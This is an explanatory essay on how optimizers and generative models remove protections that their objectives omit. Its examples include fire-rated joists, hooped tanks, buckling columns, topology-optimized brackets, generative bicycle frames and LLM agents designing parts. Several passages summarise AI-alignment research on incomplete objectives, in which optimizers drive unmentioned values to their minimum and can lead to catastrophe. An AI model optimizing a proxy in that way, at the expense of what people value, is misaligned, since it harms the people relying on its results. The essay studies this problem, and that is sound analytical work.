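| UL's 2x10 floor, 2012 | 100% of design load | 7:04 |
| Acceptance test for I-joists | 50% of design load | 15:30 |
| Truss industry's proposal | 100% of design load | 26:00 |

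I-joist makers use the third of these. Zelinka and colleagues explain that the 15.5-minute figure comes from a calculation for a solid 2x10. One way to pass is to staple sacrificial panels to the web. With a 7/16-inch panel on each side, the total thickness is 0.375 + 2 × 0.4375 = 1.25 inches, which takes about 25 minutes to burn through at the standard rate. The panels restore thickness where fire attacks the joist, but this protection is now stated explicitly and has to pass a test.

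The truss makers' trade association, SBCA, wants to abolish the exemption for lumber. Its *Fire Protection* proposes covering all floors unless they can last 26 minutes at full design load, about the time UL measured for engineered floors with gypsum board. SBCA warns that firefighters may wrongly rely on a traditional "20-minute rule" in houses with exposed 2x10s. SBCA has a commercial interest, because the exemption lets builders avoid the cost of a ceiling by choosing solid lumber over its members' trusses. But UL's results support its warning about 2x10s.

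Other critics saw no need for the layer at all. *Light Frame Wood Construction*, a set of talking points, calls the additional barrier in houses an erroneous requirement and argues that few firefighters have died when lightweight construction collapsed.

### What the casualty records show

Those talking points rely on *Light Frame Wood Construction*, a 1992 study for the National Fire Protection Research Foundation whose participants included makers of joists and trusses. The study reports that 1,191 American firefighters died on duty from 1980 to 1989. Collapsing roofs and floors killed 45 of them, and only about five of those deaths involved lightweight construction.

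These figures are weak evidence about I-joist floors in houses. The lightweight cases listed were truss collapses, mostly in shops and other commercial buildings, and none in a home. I-joists were still coming into use during the 1980s, so most of the houses that burned probably did not have them.

Kerber and colleagues cite an analysis which found that firefighters' deaths from traumatic injuries inside burning structures rose from 1.8 per 100,000 structure fires in the late 1970s to about 3 in the late 1990s. But these deaths include firefighters who got lost or were caught by a rapidly spreading fire, so the increase does not isolate the effect of weaker floors. They also cite a review that found 118 reports of residential collapses between January 2005 and March 2011, which injured 128 firefighters.

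Their list of fatal collapses that federal investigators examined from 1997 onward includes thirteen involving floors, eight of dimensional lumber and five of engineered wood. Solid lumber clearly did not make burning floors safe to stand on. Whether engineered floors were more dangerous depends on how common they were among the floors that burned. If they made up 20% of those floors, they were 2.5 times as likely as lumber floors to be involved in a fatal collapse, since (5/20) ÷ (8/80) = 2.5. If they made up half, they were only 5/8 as likely. Neither side's casualty figures include this share, so they cannot show how many lives the extra wood in a solid joist has saved.

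## What mathematics says happens to a protection left out of the objective

Simple mathematics shows when an optimizer removes a protection that its objective omits, such as the fire resistance of a solid joist, and when it happens to keep it.

### A tank with hoops

Consider a steel pressure tank with a wall *t* millimetres thick. Hoops around the outside, with an average thickness of *p* millimetres, stop a crack from running the length of the tank, but the specification does not mention cracks. It requires only a wall thickness of at least *t*₀. If each millimetre of wall costs *a* and each millimetre of hoop costs *b*, the optimizer's problem is to

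minimise *at* + *bp*, subject to *t* ≥ *t*₀ and *p* ≥ 0.

The hoops cost money and don't help meet the requirement, so the cheapest tank has *t* = *t*₀ and *p* = 0. Suppose *a* is £100, *b* is £80 and *t*₀ is 10 mm. An old tank with a 12 mm wall and 4 mm hoops costs £1,520, and the cheapest tank costs £1,000. Minimising cost would remove the hoops even if they cost a penny and saved a life every year, because the problem contains no term for lives.

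Real hoops also help to hold the pressure. If a millimetre of hoop is worth *k* millimetres of wall, the requirement becomes

*t* + *kp* ≥ *t*₀.

Spending a pound on the wall adds 1/*a* of strength, and spending it on hoops adds *k*/*b*, so the optimizer keeps hoops only if *k*/*b* is greater than 1/*a*. The table's figures are for a wall that must be at least 4 mm thick to hold liquid.

| Strength of hoops (*k*) | Price of hoops per mm | Cheapest tank | Cost |
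|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | £80 | 10 mm wall, no hoops | £1,000 |
| 0.9 | £80 | 4 mm wall, 6.7 mm hoops | £933 |
| 0.9 | £95 | 10 mm wall, no hoops | £1,000 |

The £933 tank is well protected against cracks only because hoops happen to be a cheap source of strength. When their price rises by £15, the design no longer includes any hoops, although cracks are as dangerous as before.

This all-or-nothing result comes from assuming that every millimetre of hoop adds the same strength. If each millimetre adds less than the last, the cheapest tank may have both hoops and extra wall. The amount of hoop still depends on prices and strength, and could easily be too little to stop a crack.

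### A theorem about incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result. They wrote about AI systems, but their model covers any optimizer with an incomplete objective. In the model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and wants more of each, but the objective includes only some of them. Each attribute has a minimum value, and because they all compete for limited resources, they cannot all increase indefinitely.

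If the optimizer settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the objective is at its lowest value. If one were above its minimum, the optimizer could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the objective, and get a better score, so it would not have finished. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal", since removing a useless brace from a bridge, for example, benefits the bridge's owner.

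The paper's example of harm is a program that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. No score can fall below zero, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100, so the best total is 20, with 5 for each. The scores start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, a total of 16. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, the optimizer eventually raises each of those to √50, or about 7.1, and reduces the other two to zero, for a total of 14.1. The total may first rise close to 20, so early results can look excellent.

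The loss in this example is limited because the scores stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers losses with no such limit. It assumes that pushing the attributes far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or bad. Optimizing a fixed incomplete objective will then end with well-being below any given level, however low, provided at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. A reviewer in NeurIPS's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) took this to mean roughly that the optimizer does arbitrarily badly if an arbitrarily bad region exists. The NeurIPS review summary also raised doubts about how well the result applies to present-day systems.

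For hardware, the result about minimum values is more useful than the one about unlimited losses, because a tank cannot have fewer than zero hoops and a burst tank does a finite amount of damage. Both results assume that giving up any attribute frees resources for something else. That assumption fails for a thick stone wall that holds up a roof and stops fire. Thinning the wall to remove its fire resistance would weaken it, so an optimizer that has to preserve the wall's strength will preserve its fire resistance too.

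### Two ways for a column to buckle

An optimizer can also remove a protection that is only a gap between two numbers. A column made of slender bars or thin plates can buckle in two ways. The whole column may bow sideways (overall buckling), or the bars or plates may bend into waves between their supports (local buckling). To save weight, designers usually made both happen at the same load, since extra strength against either seemed wasted.

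In 1962 the engineers Koiter and Skaloud warned that such a column might be unusually sensitive to small imperfections. *Buckling of Shells* (Bushnell, 1981) describes how later work confirmed this. The Dutch engineer van der Neut analysed a column made of two thin plates held apart by webs. Once the plates buckle, they keep only about 41% of their stiffness against further compression. A column that would have bowed at a load of 100 with flat plates can then bow at about 41. Plates that are slightly wavy to begin with lose stiffness gradually, before they reach their own buckling load.

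A lattice column, whose main bars are joined by lighter diagonals, makes the arithmetic easier. Let *s* be the load as a fraction of the local buckling load. A bar that starts with waves of height *A* has waves of height *A*/(1 − *s*) under load. Squeezing a wavy bar bends it further, so it shortens more easily than a straight one. Its stiffness, as a fraction of a straight bar's, is

1 ÷ [1 + *A*²/(2*r*²(1 − *s*)³)],

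where *r* is a quarter of the diameter for a solid round bar. The column bows when the load reaches the overall buckling load multiplied by this fraction. If the overall and local buckling loads are equal, that happens when

(1 − *s*)⁴ = *A*²*s*/(2*r*²).

For bars 20 mm in diameter with waves of 0.5 mm, *s* is 0.75, so the column loses a quarter of its strength. Making the bars ten times straighter still leaves a loss of 8%, because the loss is roughly proportional to the square root of the waviness.

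On a graph of load against wave height, the line for a perfect column rises vertically from zero to a load of 100, where the column buckles. The line for the imperfect column starts at a wave height of 0.5 mm and curves to the right as the column bows, reaching 1 mm at a load of 50 and 2 mm at 75.

The table compares columns of equal weight. It assumes that designers can raise one buckling load only by lowering the other in proportion.

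| Overall load | Local load | Strength with straight bars | Strength with 0.5 mm waves | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 141 | 71 | 68 | 4% |
| 89 | 112 | 89 | 77 | 14% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 25% |
| 122 | 82 | 82 | 67 | 18% |

A traditional column with stout bars might resemble the top row. The gap between its two buckling loads protects it from waviness, although no drawing records this. An optimizer that checks both loads assuming the bars are perfectly straight will close the gap, because doing so appears to raise the strength from 71 to 100.

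The balanced column is still stronger than the traditional one, at 75 against 68, and the best column in the table beats the balanced one by only 2 units. Thompson and Lewis found a similar shift for van der Neut's column, where small imperfections moved the best design to an overall buckling load slightly below the local one. Rothwell (1974), in *An experimental investigation of the efficiency of a range of channel section struts*, notes that larger imperfections may virtually eliminate the optimum. Bushnell also cites Crawford and Hedgepeth, who concluded that making the two loads equal carries no great penalty. Byskov (2004), in *Mode Interaction in Structures*, agrees that this "naive" design may still be the best. He adds that early analyses of lattice columns exaggerated the loss because they ignored the continuity of the bars from one bay to the next. The calculation above has the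 same fault.

The main danger is therefore that designers will believe the figure of 100. A wavy column designed with a factor of safety of 1.5 actually has a factor of 1.5 × 0.75, or about 1.13, which leaves little margin for an overload or a poor weld.

Plain thin cylinders are sensitive to imperfections even without optimization. Yang (2026), in *The Origin of Imperfection Sensitivity in the Buckling of Cylindrical Shells*, finds that a slight change in the shape of a single local imperfection can switch which instability triggers the collapse, and the buckling load then jumps.

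Optimizers also exploit errors in the formulas they use. Bushnell describes a ring-stiffened cylinder, similar to a submarine hull, that a program had made as light as possible while requiring it to withstand an outside pressure of 1,820 pounds per square inch. In the final design, four kinds of buckling limited the pressure at once. A more accurate analysis found that even a perfect cylinder would buckle at 1,646 pounds per square inch, about 10% below the required pressure. Bushnell also notes that real submarines have rings farther apart than a simple optimizer would place them, because welders need room to work.

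### A forest with firebreaks

Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, use a model forest to study systems that designers have tuned to expected disturbances. The forest is a grid of 32 by 32 cells, each either empty or holding one tree. A spark lands on one cell, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to it. Sparks are much more common in one part of the grid than elsewhere. An optimizer plants trees one at a time, each time choosing the cell that most increases the average number of trees left after a fire.

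This procedure can leave trees in more than 90% of the cells on average. The trees stand in compact blocks separated by firebreaks, which are lines of empty cells. The blocks are small where sparks are common and large where they are rare. But if the sparks start to fall evenly over the grid, large fires become more common than small ones. A single tree in a firebreak also lets a fire through. A forest planted at random leaves far fewer trees on average, but small changes hardly affect it.

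A single row of 98 cells shows the same effect. Suppose every spark lands in the left half and is equally likely to hit any of its 49 cells. The best evenly spaced plan leaves every seventh cell on the left empty, which makes seven blocks of six trees, and fills the right half with 49 trees. A spark then burns 6 × 42/49 = 5.1 trees on average. If the gap between the halves is filled with a tree, one spark in seven burns 56 trees, and the average rises to 12.4. A spark that lands on the right burns 49 trees even with every firebreak in place.

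A firebreak the size of a single tree in the middle of the right half would reduce that loss to 24. If foresters put it there out of habit, it would be an unwritten protection. An optimizer run on the assumption that there are no sparks on the right would put a tree in the gap.

Carlson and Doyle say their model is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system", though they mention the Ariane 5 crash as an example of similar fragility. Critics have focused on a different claim, that optimization explains why disaster sizes often follow a power law, in which very large events are rare but not negligible. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that Carlson and Doyle derive this pattern by assuming other power laws. The fragility of the 98-cell row does not depend on those assumptions.

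### Copying designs without knowing the ground

A generative model imitates past designs instead of minimising cost, so its training does not directly favour removing a protection. The model can still put the protection in the wrong places.

Suppose an office has records of 1,000 buildings. On soft ground, its engineers always added a tie, a beam that stops the foundations from spreading apart. On firm ground they never did. There were 300 buildings on soft ground, but the records do not give the type of ground. A model trained on them learns that 30% of buildings have a tie. If the office uses it for 1,000 new buildings on the same mixture of sites, the expected result is:

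| | Past designs | New designs |
|---|---|---|
| Soft ground, with tie | 300 | 90 |
| Soft ground, no tie | 0 | 210 |
| Firm ground, with tie | 0 | 210 |
| Firm ground, no tie | 700 | 490 |

On soft ground, 70% of the new buildings lack the tie. A reviewer who compares the old and new drawings will find nothing wrong, because exactly 30% of the designs in each set have ties and every new design looks like some old one. An engineer who copied the most common past design would do even worse, leaving out the tie everywhere.

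Now suppose that the model proposes several designs for each site and the office builds the cheapest. If the designs differ in cost only because of the tie, the chosen one has a tie only when all the others do. With *n* proposals, the probability is 0.3ⁿ:

- 1 proposal: 30%
- 2 proposals: 9%
- 5 proposals: 0.24%

With five proposals per site, on average fewer than one of the 300 buildings on soft ground would have a tie. Larger differences in other costs would weaken this effect, because a design with a tie could then be the cheapest. Requiring new designs to look conventional would not help, because buildings without ties are conventional too.

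In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) distinguish between training a system to imitate people's actions and scoring it on outcomes, and they consider scoring more dangerous. The office in this example starts with imitation, then adds scoring when it picks the cheapest proposal.

If the records include the type of ground, the model can learn that buildings on soft ground always have ties, even if the records don't include the ties' purpose. It will then put ties in the right places, provided someone enters the correct ground type for each new site. Another recorded detail, such as the street or the depth of the piles that the client requested, could work almost as well if it reliably indicates soft ground.

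If all 1,000 past buildings had ties, the model would copy them everywhere. The protection would survive even though nobody knew its purpose, but the office would pay for about 700 ties it did not need.

Both good results assume the model never makes a mistake. If it leaves out a necessary tie in 1% of its proposals, and the office picks the cheapest of 100, the chance that the chosen design lacks a necessary tie is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The office can prevent this by rejecting any design without a feature that every comparable past design had. Unless all the past designs had the tie, the office again needs the ground type to know which ones are comparable.

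An office that cannot find out the ground type could still put a tie in every building. Suppose a tie costs £500, 30% of buildings are on soft ground, and each of those has a 5% chance of suffering £200,000 of damage without a tie. Adding the tie then prevents an average loss of 0.3 × 0.05 × £200,000 = £3,000 per building. But somebody who knew enough to make this calculation would probably test the ground instead.

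### Putting protections back

The most direct remedy is to add the protection to the requirements. If engineers know that 3 mm hoops will stop a crack, they can require *p* ≥ 3. With *k* = 0.5 and hoops at £80, the cheapest tank then has an 8.5 mm wall and costs £1,090, only £90 more than the tank without hoops.

Similar methods exist for buckling. Columns optimized with ordinary buckling limits alone have failed below their calculated buckling load. *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames* (Ferrari and Sigmund, 2025) adds two terms to the computer optimization, for the slope and curvature of the load curve just after buckling, and obtains stable designs that are less sensitive to imperfections. *Optimization of Imperfection‐Sensitive Structures* treats the imperfections as random and optimizes a column for reliability, which changes the best design significantly.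 These methods work only for hazards that somebody has thought of.

Suppose a cautious company raises the required strength by 25%. The cheapest tank then has a 12.5 mm wall and costs £1,250, but it still has no hoops. The thicker wall helps against rust, thin plate and excess pressure, whether or not anyone had these in mind. But it may not stop a running crack, and the tank costs £160 more than the tank with hoops, which does. The company therefore cannot rely on a margin on the stated requirement to replace a protection of a different kind.

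The company could instead keep the old 4 mm hoops without knowing why they are there, and let the optimizer change only the wall. The tank would then cost £1,120, which is £400 less than the old one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in their model, any improvement in the optimizer's score is a real improvement if it holds every unmentioned attribute constant. They concede that this is difficult when the list of attributes is long and largely unknown. In this example, the optimizer has thinned the wall from 12 mm to 8 mm, and the old thickness may have protected against rust.

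Another option is to optimize less. Carlson and Doyle note that engineers commonly settle for less than the peak yield. Marklund and colleagues prove, under their assumptions about highly capable AI systems, that limiting a system's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. The right amount is harder to determine for a particular product. A company that chooses a design halfway between the old tank and the £1,000 one gets an 11 mm wall and 2 mm hoops. If hoops must be 3 mm thick to stop a crack, the company has spent £160 on hoops that are too thin to work.

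Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also let the person revise the objective at regular intervals. If the optimizer works slowly and wastes nothing, and the objective always contains whatever the person values most at the margin, each step is guaranteed to be an improvement. But the person has to notice what is getting worse. Users of a recommendation program may complain within weeks that everything looks the same. A tank without hoops, like a floor with thinner joists, shows no fault in ordinary use, so somebody would have to test a cracked tank deliberately to discover the problem.

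## Computer experiments with optimizers and generative models

The tank with hoops is simple enough to solve by hand. Researchers also run optimizers on brackets, beams and ship parts, and the results agree closely with the theory. Generative models lose protections in different ways.

### What topology optimization removes

Topology optimization is a method for deciding where material should go within a given space. A typical program designs a bracket as follows:

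1. An engineer specifies the space the bracket may occupy, its supports, the loads on it and how much material it may contain.
2. The program divides the space into thousands of small elements and gives each a density between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid).
3. It calculates how the bracket deforms under the loads.
4. It works out how much stiffness the bracket would lose if each element became slightly less dense.
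5. It moves material from the elements that contribute least to those that contribute most, then returns to step 3 until the design stops changing.

In a common version of topology optimization, an element's stiffness is proportional to the cube of its density. A half-dense element uses half the material of a solid one but has an eighth of its stiffness, so the program gets a better score by making each element solid or empty.

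The score is usually compliance, which for a single force is the force multiplied by the distance it moves the part. Lower compliance means a stiffer part. If the stated loads do not strain an element, removing it does not make the part less stiff, so the program empties it. That element might have slowed a fire or stopped a crack, but the calculation includes neither fire nor cracks.

The optimized structure often has no spare members. Jansen, Lombaert and colleagues (2014) warn in *Topology optimization of fail-safe structures using a simplified local damage model* that such designs are especially vulnerable to local damage. The problem is worse for trusses. Fairclough, He and colleagues (2023) explain in *Adaptive topology optimization of fail-safe truss structures* that the optimal truss uses only the most efficient path for the load, so it collapses if it loses any one member.

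Margins on the stated requirements disappear too. *Topology optimization of shipboard components for Navy shock certification* (2026) describes a program that made a part as light as possible within two limits. The calculated stress in a shock could not exceed 235 MPa, the metal's yield stress, and the part's lowest natural frequency had to be at least 25 Hz. The final design had a stress of 234.975 MPa and was at the frequency limit, although a solid block filling the same space would have had a lowest natural frequency of 37.87 Hz. The actual peak stress may exceed the limit, because the program used an approximation that can underestimate it.

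The researchers added the frequency limit, which was not a navy requirement, to keep the optimizer from producing a part in disconnected pieces. An engineer would not normally need to write down that a part must be in one piece.

### Loads that nobody stated

*STORX* (2026), which presents a set of optimization programs, notes that designs optimized for one load often perform poorly under others. A beam optimized for two loads developed several paths for carrying them.

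*When Generative Design Backfires*, an opinion article on an engineering news site, makes a similar point about a General Motors seat-belt bracket. The bracket was reportedly 40% lighter and 20% stronger than the usual design, and its long, thin members suited the pull of a belt in a crash. But the article argues that these members would not work if somebody sat on them. For example, a steel rod 4 mm thick and 200 mm long can resist a pull of about 3.1 kN if the steel yields at 250 MPa. If its ends can pivot, it buckles under a push of 0.62 kN, the weight of a 63 kg person.

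The writer judged the bracket by its appearance and reported no test. The writer also reported seeing no commercial tool that could respond to buckling, which is a limitation of those tools and not of optimization in general.

The person using a generative design program still has to decide what problem it should solve. In *Investigating and Characterizing the Systemic Variability When Using Generative Design* (2024), nine groups, nearly all of them graduate students, used the same commercial program to design the strongest wall mount they could with up to 100 g of plastic. The researchers printed the designs, loaded them until they broke, and found a 592% spread in performance. Some of that spread came from printing, because printed plastic is weaker between its layers. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of how each group stated the problem.

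### Buying protection back

When researchers add a hazard to the problem, optimizers often restore the missing protection. *Topology optimization for simplified structural fire safety* (2016) required structures to keep a certain stiffness after a set time in a fire. As the researchers extended the time, the program added redundant members or made members thicker, restoring the kind of thickness that I-joists had lost.

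Redundancy can be expensive. Fairclough and colleagues consider a truss that holds a load at some distance from a wall, with three possible anchor points. If the load is 100 kN, acting parallel to the wall and 1 m from it, and the steel yields at 250 MPa, their solution gives the following weights (ignoring buckling):

| Requirement | Each diagonal bar | Middle bar | Steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the load | 283 mm² | None | 6.3 kg |
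| Carry it after losing any one bar | 566 mm² | 400 mm² | 15.7 kg |

The redundant truss needs 2.5 times as much steel. If one diagonal breaks, the other has to carry 141 kN instead of 71 kN, and the middle bar has to carry 100 kN.

Other protections require much less extra material. In *Reliability-based Topology Optimization using Large Deviation Theory* (2026), a limit on the probability of failure reduced it from 1.58% to 0.12% for an L-shaped beam. The material filled 28% of the available space instead of 26%, an increase of about 8%. But the beam only had to withstand the random variations in the model, not the loss of a whole member.

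A solid part has no separate members to delete, so Jansen and colleagues imitate damage by removing a square patch of material. The program tries the patch in every possible position and looks for the design whose worst case is least bad:

minimise the largest of *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ,

where *c*ⱼ is the compliance with patch *j* missing. Each position requires a separate calculation of how the part deforms, which makes the method very slow. According to Hamann and Kriegesmann (2026), in *Fail-safe topology optimization using artificial neural networks*, later researchers found that patches laid side by side without overlapping gave similar protection with far fewer calculations.

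A program can also create redundancy without modelling damage. If it limits how much material may be in any small neighbourhood, it has to replace thick members with many thin ones, which adds little computing time. Hamann and Kriegesmann cite a comparison in which designs optimized for actual damage consistently tolerated it better than designs made with this limit. The limit also needed a lot of adjustment to work well. A rule about form can therefore provide some protection even when the program doesn't model the hazard behind it, but less than a rule based on the hazard.

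### How optimizers get around a safety rule

The redundant truss needs 2.5 times as much material as the original two-bar truss because it has only three anchor points. When Fairclough and colleagues allowed more and more anchor points along the wall, the amount of material fell almost to that of the original. The program had replaced each diagonal with a bundle of thin bars. The truss could lose any one of these bars with hardly any effect, so it met the rule with almost no extra material.

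Suppose each bundle has *n* equal bars lying almost on top of one another. If one bar breaks, the remaining *n* − 1 must be able to carry the full load, so the truss needs *n*/(*n* − 1) times as much steel as the one without redundancy. With ten bars per bundle, the weight rises only from 6.3 kg to 7.0 kg, but a lorry that hits one bundle will break all ten bars.

Fairclough and colleagues suggest that bundles may be suitable when the danger is fracture. For explosions and impacts, the distance between members matters, so they instead remove every bar that passes through a circle of a given radius.

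In *Simultaneous topology and fastener layout optimization of assemblies considering joint failure* (2020), researchers used a program to design an assembly with four joints that could survive the failure of any one. Without a minimum distance between the joints, the program placed them on top of each other in pairs, which the paper calls "ideal (but unphysical) redundancy". With a minimum distance, the design lost only a little stiffness when a joint failed. A design optimized without considering failure was stiffer when intact, but in the worst case it was left with a single working joint.

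A list of possible damage may also be too short. *A 140 line MATLAB code for topology optimization problems with probabilistic parameters* (2025) optimized a beam against 60 positions of a damaged patch. The beam's average compliance was 380 over those positions but 491, or 29% worse, over all possible positions.

These results complicate the advice to turn unwritten protections into requirements. An old bridge with four girders several metres apart is protected by both the spare girders and the space between them. If an engineer writes only "the bridge must survive the loss of any one girder", the requirement doesn't cover the spacing, and an optimizer may remove that space.

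### Bicycle frames that looked right

A generative model can learn that a bicycle frame must be in one piece without an explicit rule, because the frames it learns from are in one piece. But it may not learn this precisely enough. MIT News' *To excel at engineering design, generative AI must learn to innovate* describes experiments in which Lyle Regenwetter, Faez Ahmed and colleagues trained three generative models on thousands of frames, some commercial and some built by hobbyists.

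| What the training rewarded | Resulting frames |
|---|---|
| Resemblance | Realistic; none much better than existing frames, and some heavier and weaker |
| Resemblance and performance | Some lighter and stronger, but others with parts that overlapped or did not fit |
| Resemblance, performance and physical constraints | The best performance, with physically possible frames |

The model trained only for resemblance preserved the general look of bicycle frames, but a frame can look almost right and still be useless. A 500 mm tube with a 1 mm gap is 99.8% complete, but it can't carry any load across the gap. The researchers warn that a measure of resemblance may show almost no difference between a frame with such a gap and an intact one.

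The article does not give failure rates, so it is hard to say how often imitation made a frame weaker. The performance measures also covered only what the researchers chose to calculate, so a frame that is lighter and stronger in those calculations could have lost some other protection, such as tubing thick enough to survive a dent.

Lee, Jeong and Kang (2026) point out in *PhysicsBench* that the usual measures for generative models assess how varied the generated shapes are and how closely they resemble real ones, but don't test whether the geometry is valid. They add scores for surface quality, but a part with a sound surface can still be weak.

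One remedy is to train on bad designs as well as good ones. *Generative Design with Real-time Physics Explainability* (de Campos, Drygala et al., 2026) describes earlier work in which models learned from samples that broke the constraints. A model trained only on good frames may treat a 1 mm gap as a small variation. If the training data also include frames with gaps, labelled as invalid, the model can learn that the gap matters.

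De Campos and colleagues reviewed such methods and concluded that engineers generally need to treat feasibility explicitly and not expect it to emerge from the data. Bad examples help only with faults that somebody can recognise and label. If nobody knows that thin joists collapse early in a fire, the thin joists will be among the good examples.

### What the training data leave out

Generative models learn from a recorded version of each design, and different formats record different things. These are typical contents, though some datasets include more:

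| Data format | What it records | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Picture or outline | Shape from one direction | Thickness, material, joints |
| Three-dimensional surface | Outer shape | Material, welds, tolerances |
| Computer-aided design (CAD) history | Dimensions and the order of modelling steps | Loads, and reasons for the dimensions |
| Floor plan with structural walls | Position and length of walls | Reinforcement, concrete strength, ground |

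A model trained on the surfaces of steel brackets could reproduce a rounded corner, but not slow cooling after forging.

Berger, Usama and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-in-the-Loop*, say that public datasets contain only a few tens of thousands of CAD models, mostly simple ones, and omit the loads the parts must carry. Much of the better data is private. De Campos and colleagues suggest that companies train models on their own designs, which would at least include products whose service history they know. But design offices usually keep files for purposes other than training models, so the reasons for a design could still be missing.

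Some structural designers have added part of the missing context. In *Automated structural design of shear wall residential buildings using generative adversarial networks* (2021), Liao, Lu and colleagues trained StructGAN on pairs of architects' plans and engineers' drawings. Given a new plan, it places the shear walls, which resist sideways forces from wind and earthquakes. They grouped the drawings by building height and by the strength of earthquake the design had to resist, neither of which a floor plan shows. A later version, StructGAN-PHY, also uses an estimate of how the building will respond to these forces.

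Grouping the drawings this way addresses the problem in the earlier foundation tie example, where the ground type was missing, but only for conditions the researchers recorded. If engineers had also added walls because a particular contractor poured weak concrete, the model would average those walls in with the rest.

### A network that learned redundancy from examples

Hamann and Kriegesmann's experiment comes closest to testing whether a program can copy a protective feature without being given the reason for it. They produced many pairs of designs for the same loads, one optimized for stiffness alone and one optimized to tolerate damage. They then trained a neural network to turn the first kind into the second. During training, the network did not calculate what would happen if a member broke.

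The network copied much of the protection. After damage, the median compliance of its designs was 96% lower than that of the ordinary optimized designs, but 85% higher than that of designs from the slow method it imitated. As a rough illustration, a load that moves a damaged ordinary part by 100 mm would move the network's version by about 4 mm and the slow method's version by about 2 mm.

This is evidence for the transmission proposition, because the program learned redundancy from form alone. But the conditions were unusually favourable. Every target design in the training data had the protection, the protection was entirely geometric, and each example showed the same problem solved with and without it. Archives of real products rarely contain such pairs.

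Still, the researchers expected some of the network's copied structures to be disconnected, so they added a step to correct its output. The network also performed worse on problems less like those in its training data. An engineer who understood why the extra members were there could at least check whether an unfamiliar design still had a second path for the load.

### Agents that check their designs by simulation

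Language models can write the code for a CAD part, and a simulation can test the part. Berger and colleagues built such a system from several agents, language models that each perform one task and pass on the results. One plans the part, another writes the code, and two review the part's shape and strength. If a check fails, the system revises the design, up to ten times.

The researchers tested four models from Anthropic and Google on variations of 20 standard problems, such as an arched bridge. The task was to design a part that used as little material as possible while keeping a safety factor between 2 and 5, defined as the metal's yield strength divided by the greatest calculated stress. The average safety factors were 4.04 and 4.18 for the two Gemini models and 4.96 and 4.97 for the two Claude models.

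The agents seem at first to design more cautiously than an optimizer. An optimizer that minimised material would stop at a safety factor of 2. A rod in simple tension needs 2.5 times as much metal for a factor of 5 as for a factor of 2.

But the extra strength may result from where the process stopped. The first drafts were usually too strong, and the agents removed material over several rounds in response to simulation feedback. A design that enters the permitted range from above and then passes every check will tend to have a factor near 5. A system that kept trimming after the first success would probably use up this margin, but the lower limit of 2 would remain because the researchers specified it.

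Berger and colleagues describe these as averages for approved designs, but some of the designs included must have been above the permitted range of 2 to 5. If every design had been within that range, an average of 4.97 would allow a standard deviation of at most 0.3, whereas the standard deviations are about 1.5 or 1.6.

When the researchers turned off the simulation feedback and let the agents judge designs only by appearance, 6 of 27 designs were in the permitted range, compared with 49 of 83 with feedback. Without feedback, at least half of each model's designs were too strong, but 17% to 29% of the designs from three of the four models, Gemini 3 Pro and the Claude models, were too weak. The models' general tendency to overbuild did not reliably prevent weak designs.

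All four models date from late 2025, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes, but the simulation would still calculate stress only under fixed loads. Berger and colleagues leave moving loads and heat to future work. A part could have a safety factor of 4.97 in the simulation and still fail from vibration.

Agents can also look up written knowledge. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Multidisciplinary Design and Optimization (MDO) Agent Driven by Large Language Models*, gave their agent a library of design handbooks, engineering standards and past cases. The system divides the documents into passages, compares each with the user's request and gives the language model the closest matches. This could help in a case like that of Cohen's galvanized rods, whose designers missed a published warning, but only if the request resembled the warning closely enough. A protection that no handbook or standard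 mentions could reach the model only through the past cases, without an explanation of its purpose.

Human designers supply some of what the documents omit. De Campos and colleagues note that designers often judge a design by looking at it and apply criteria from experience that nobody has formalised. Their system therefore displays the predicted airflow or other physical behaviour along with the shape. But they also imagine sales staff or customers generating custom products while engineers maintain the software. Those users may not have the experience to notice that a bracket is too thin.

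### Inferring what people protect from what they left intact

A program might instead try to infer the missing purpose. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the idea that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a robot may be able to learn what they care about from the state it finds a room in.

In the paper's main example, a robot has to reach a door, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The objective includes only reaching the door, so a robot that followed it exactly would break the vase. But the vase is still intact even though a person has been walking around the room. If she had not cared about it, she would probably have broken it by now.

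The algorithm turns this reasoning into a calculation:

1. It starts with a guess about how much the person values each feature of the room, such as unbroken vases.
2. It simulates how someone with those values would have behaved over a given period.
3. It adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the room as it is now.
4. It adjusts the guess to make the present room more probable, and repeats the process.

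The robot then combines the inferred values with its stated objective and walks around the vase.

A simpler calculation shows why an intact vase is evidence that a person cares about it. Suppose a person who doesn't care about the vase takes the path through it half the time, while one who does care always walks around it. The probability that the vase survives ten crossings by the person who doesn't care is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If both kinds of person were equally likely to begin with, an intact vase makes it 67% likely after one crossing, and 99.9% likely after ten, that the person cares.

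If the person never had a chance to break the vase, its survival is no evidence that they wanted it intact. Shah and colleagues included a room where the vase was too far away for the person to have reached it in the assumed time. The algorithm learned nothing about that vase, and the robot broke it.

The method therefore needs a model of what the person could do and what each action would cause, an estimate of how long she had been acting, and a list of features she might care about. It must also assume that she acted more or less sensibly. The experiments took place in small grid worlds, where a computer can consider every possible past.

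Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) extended the method in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*. Their program learns which features matter and uses neural networks to simulate backwards from the present state, so it doesn't need to list every possible past. In simulations of moving robots, it could reproduce a skill from a single state sampled from a skilled performance. The experiments did not test whether it could recover protections in manufactured objects.

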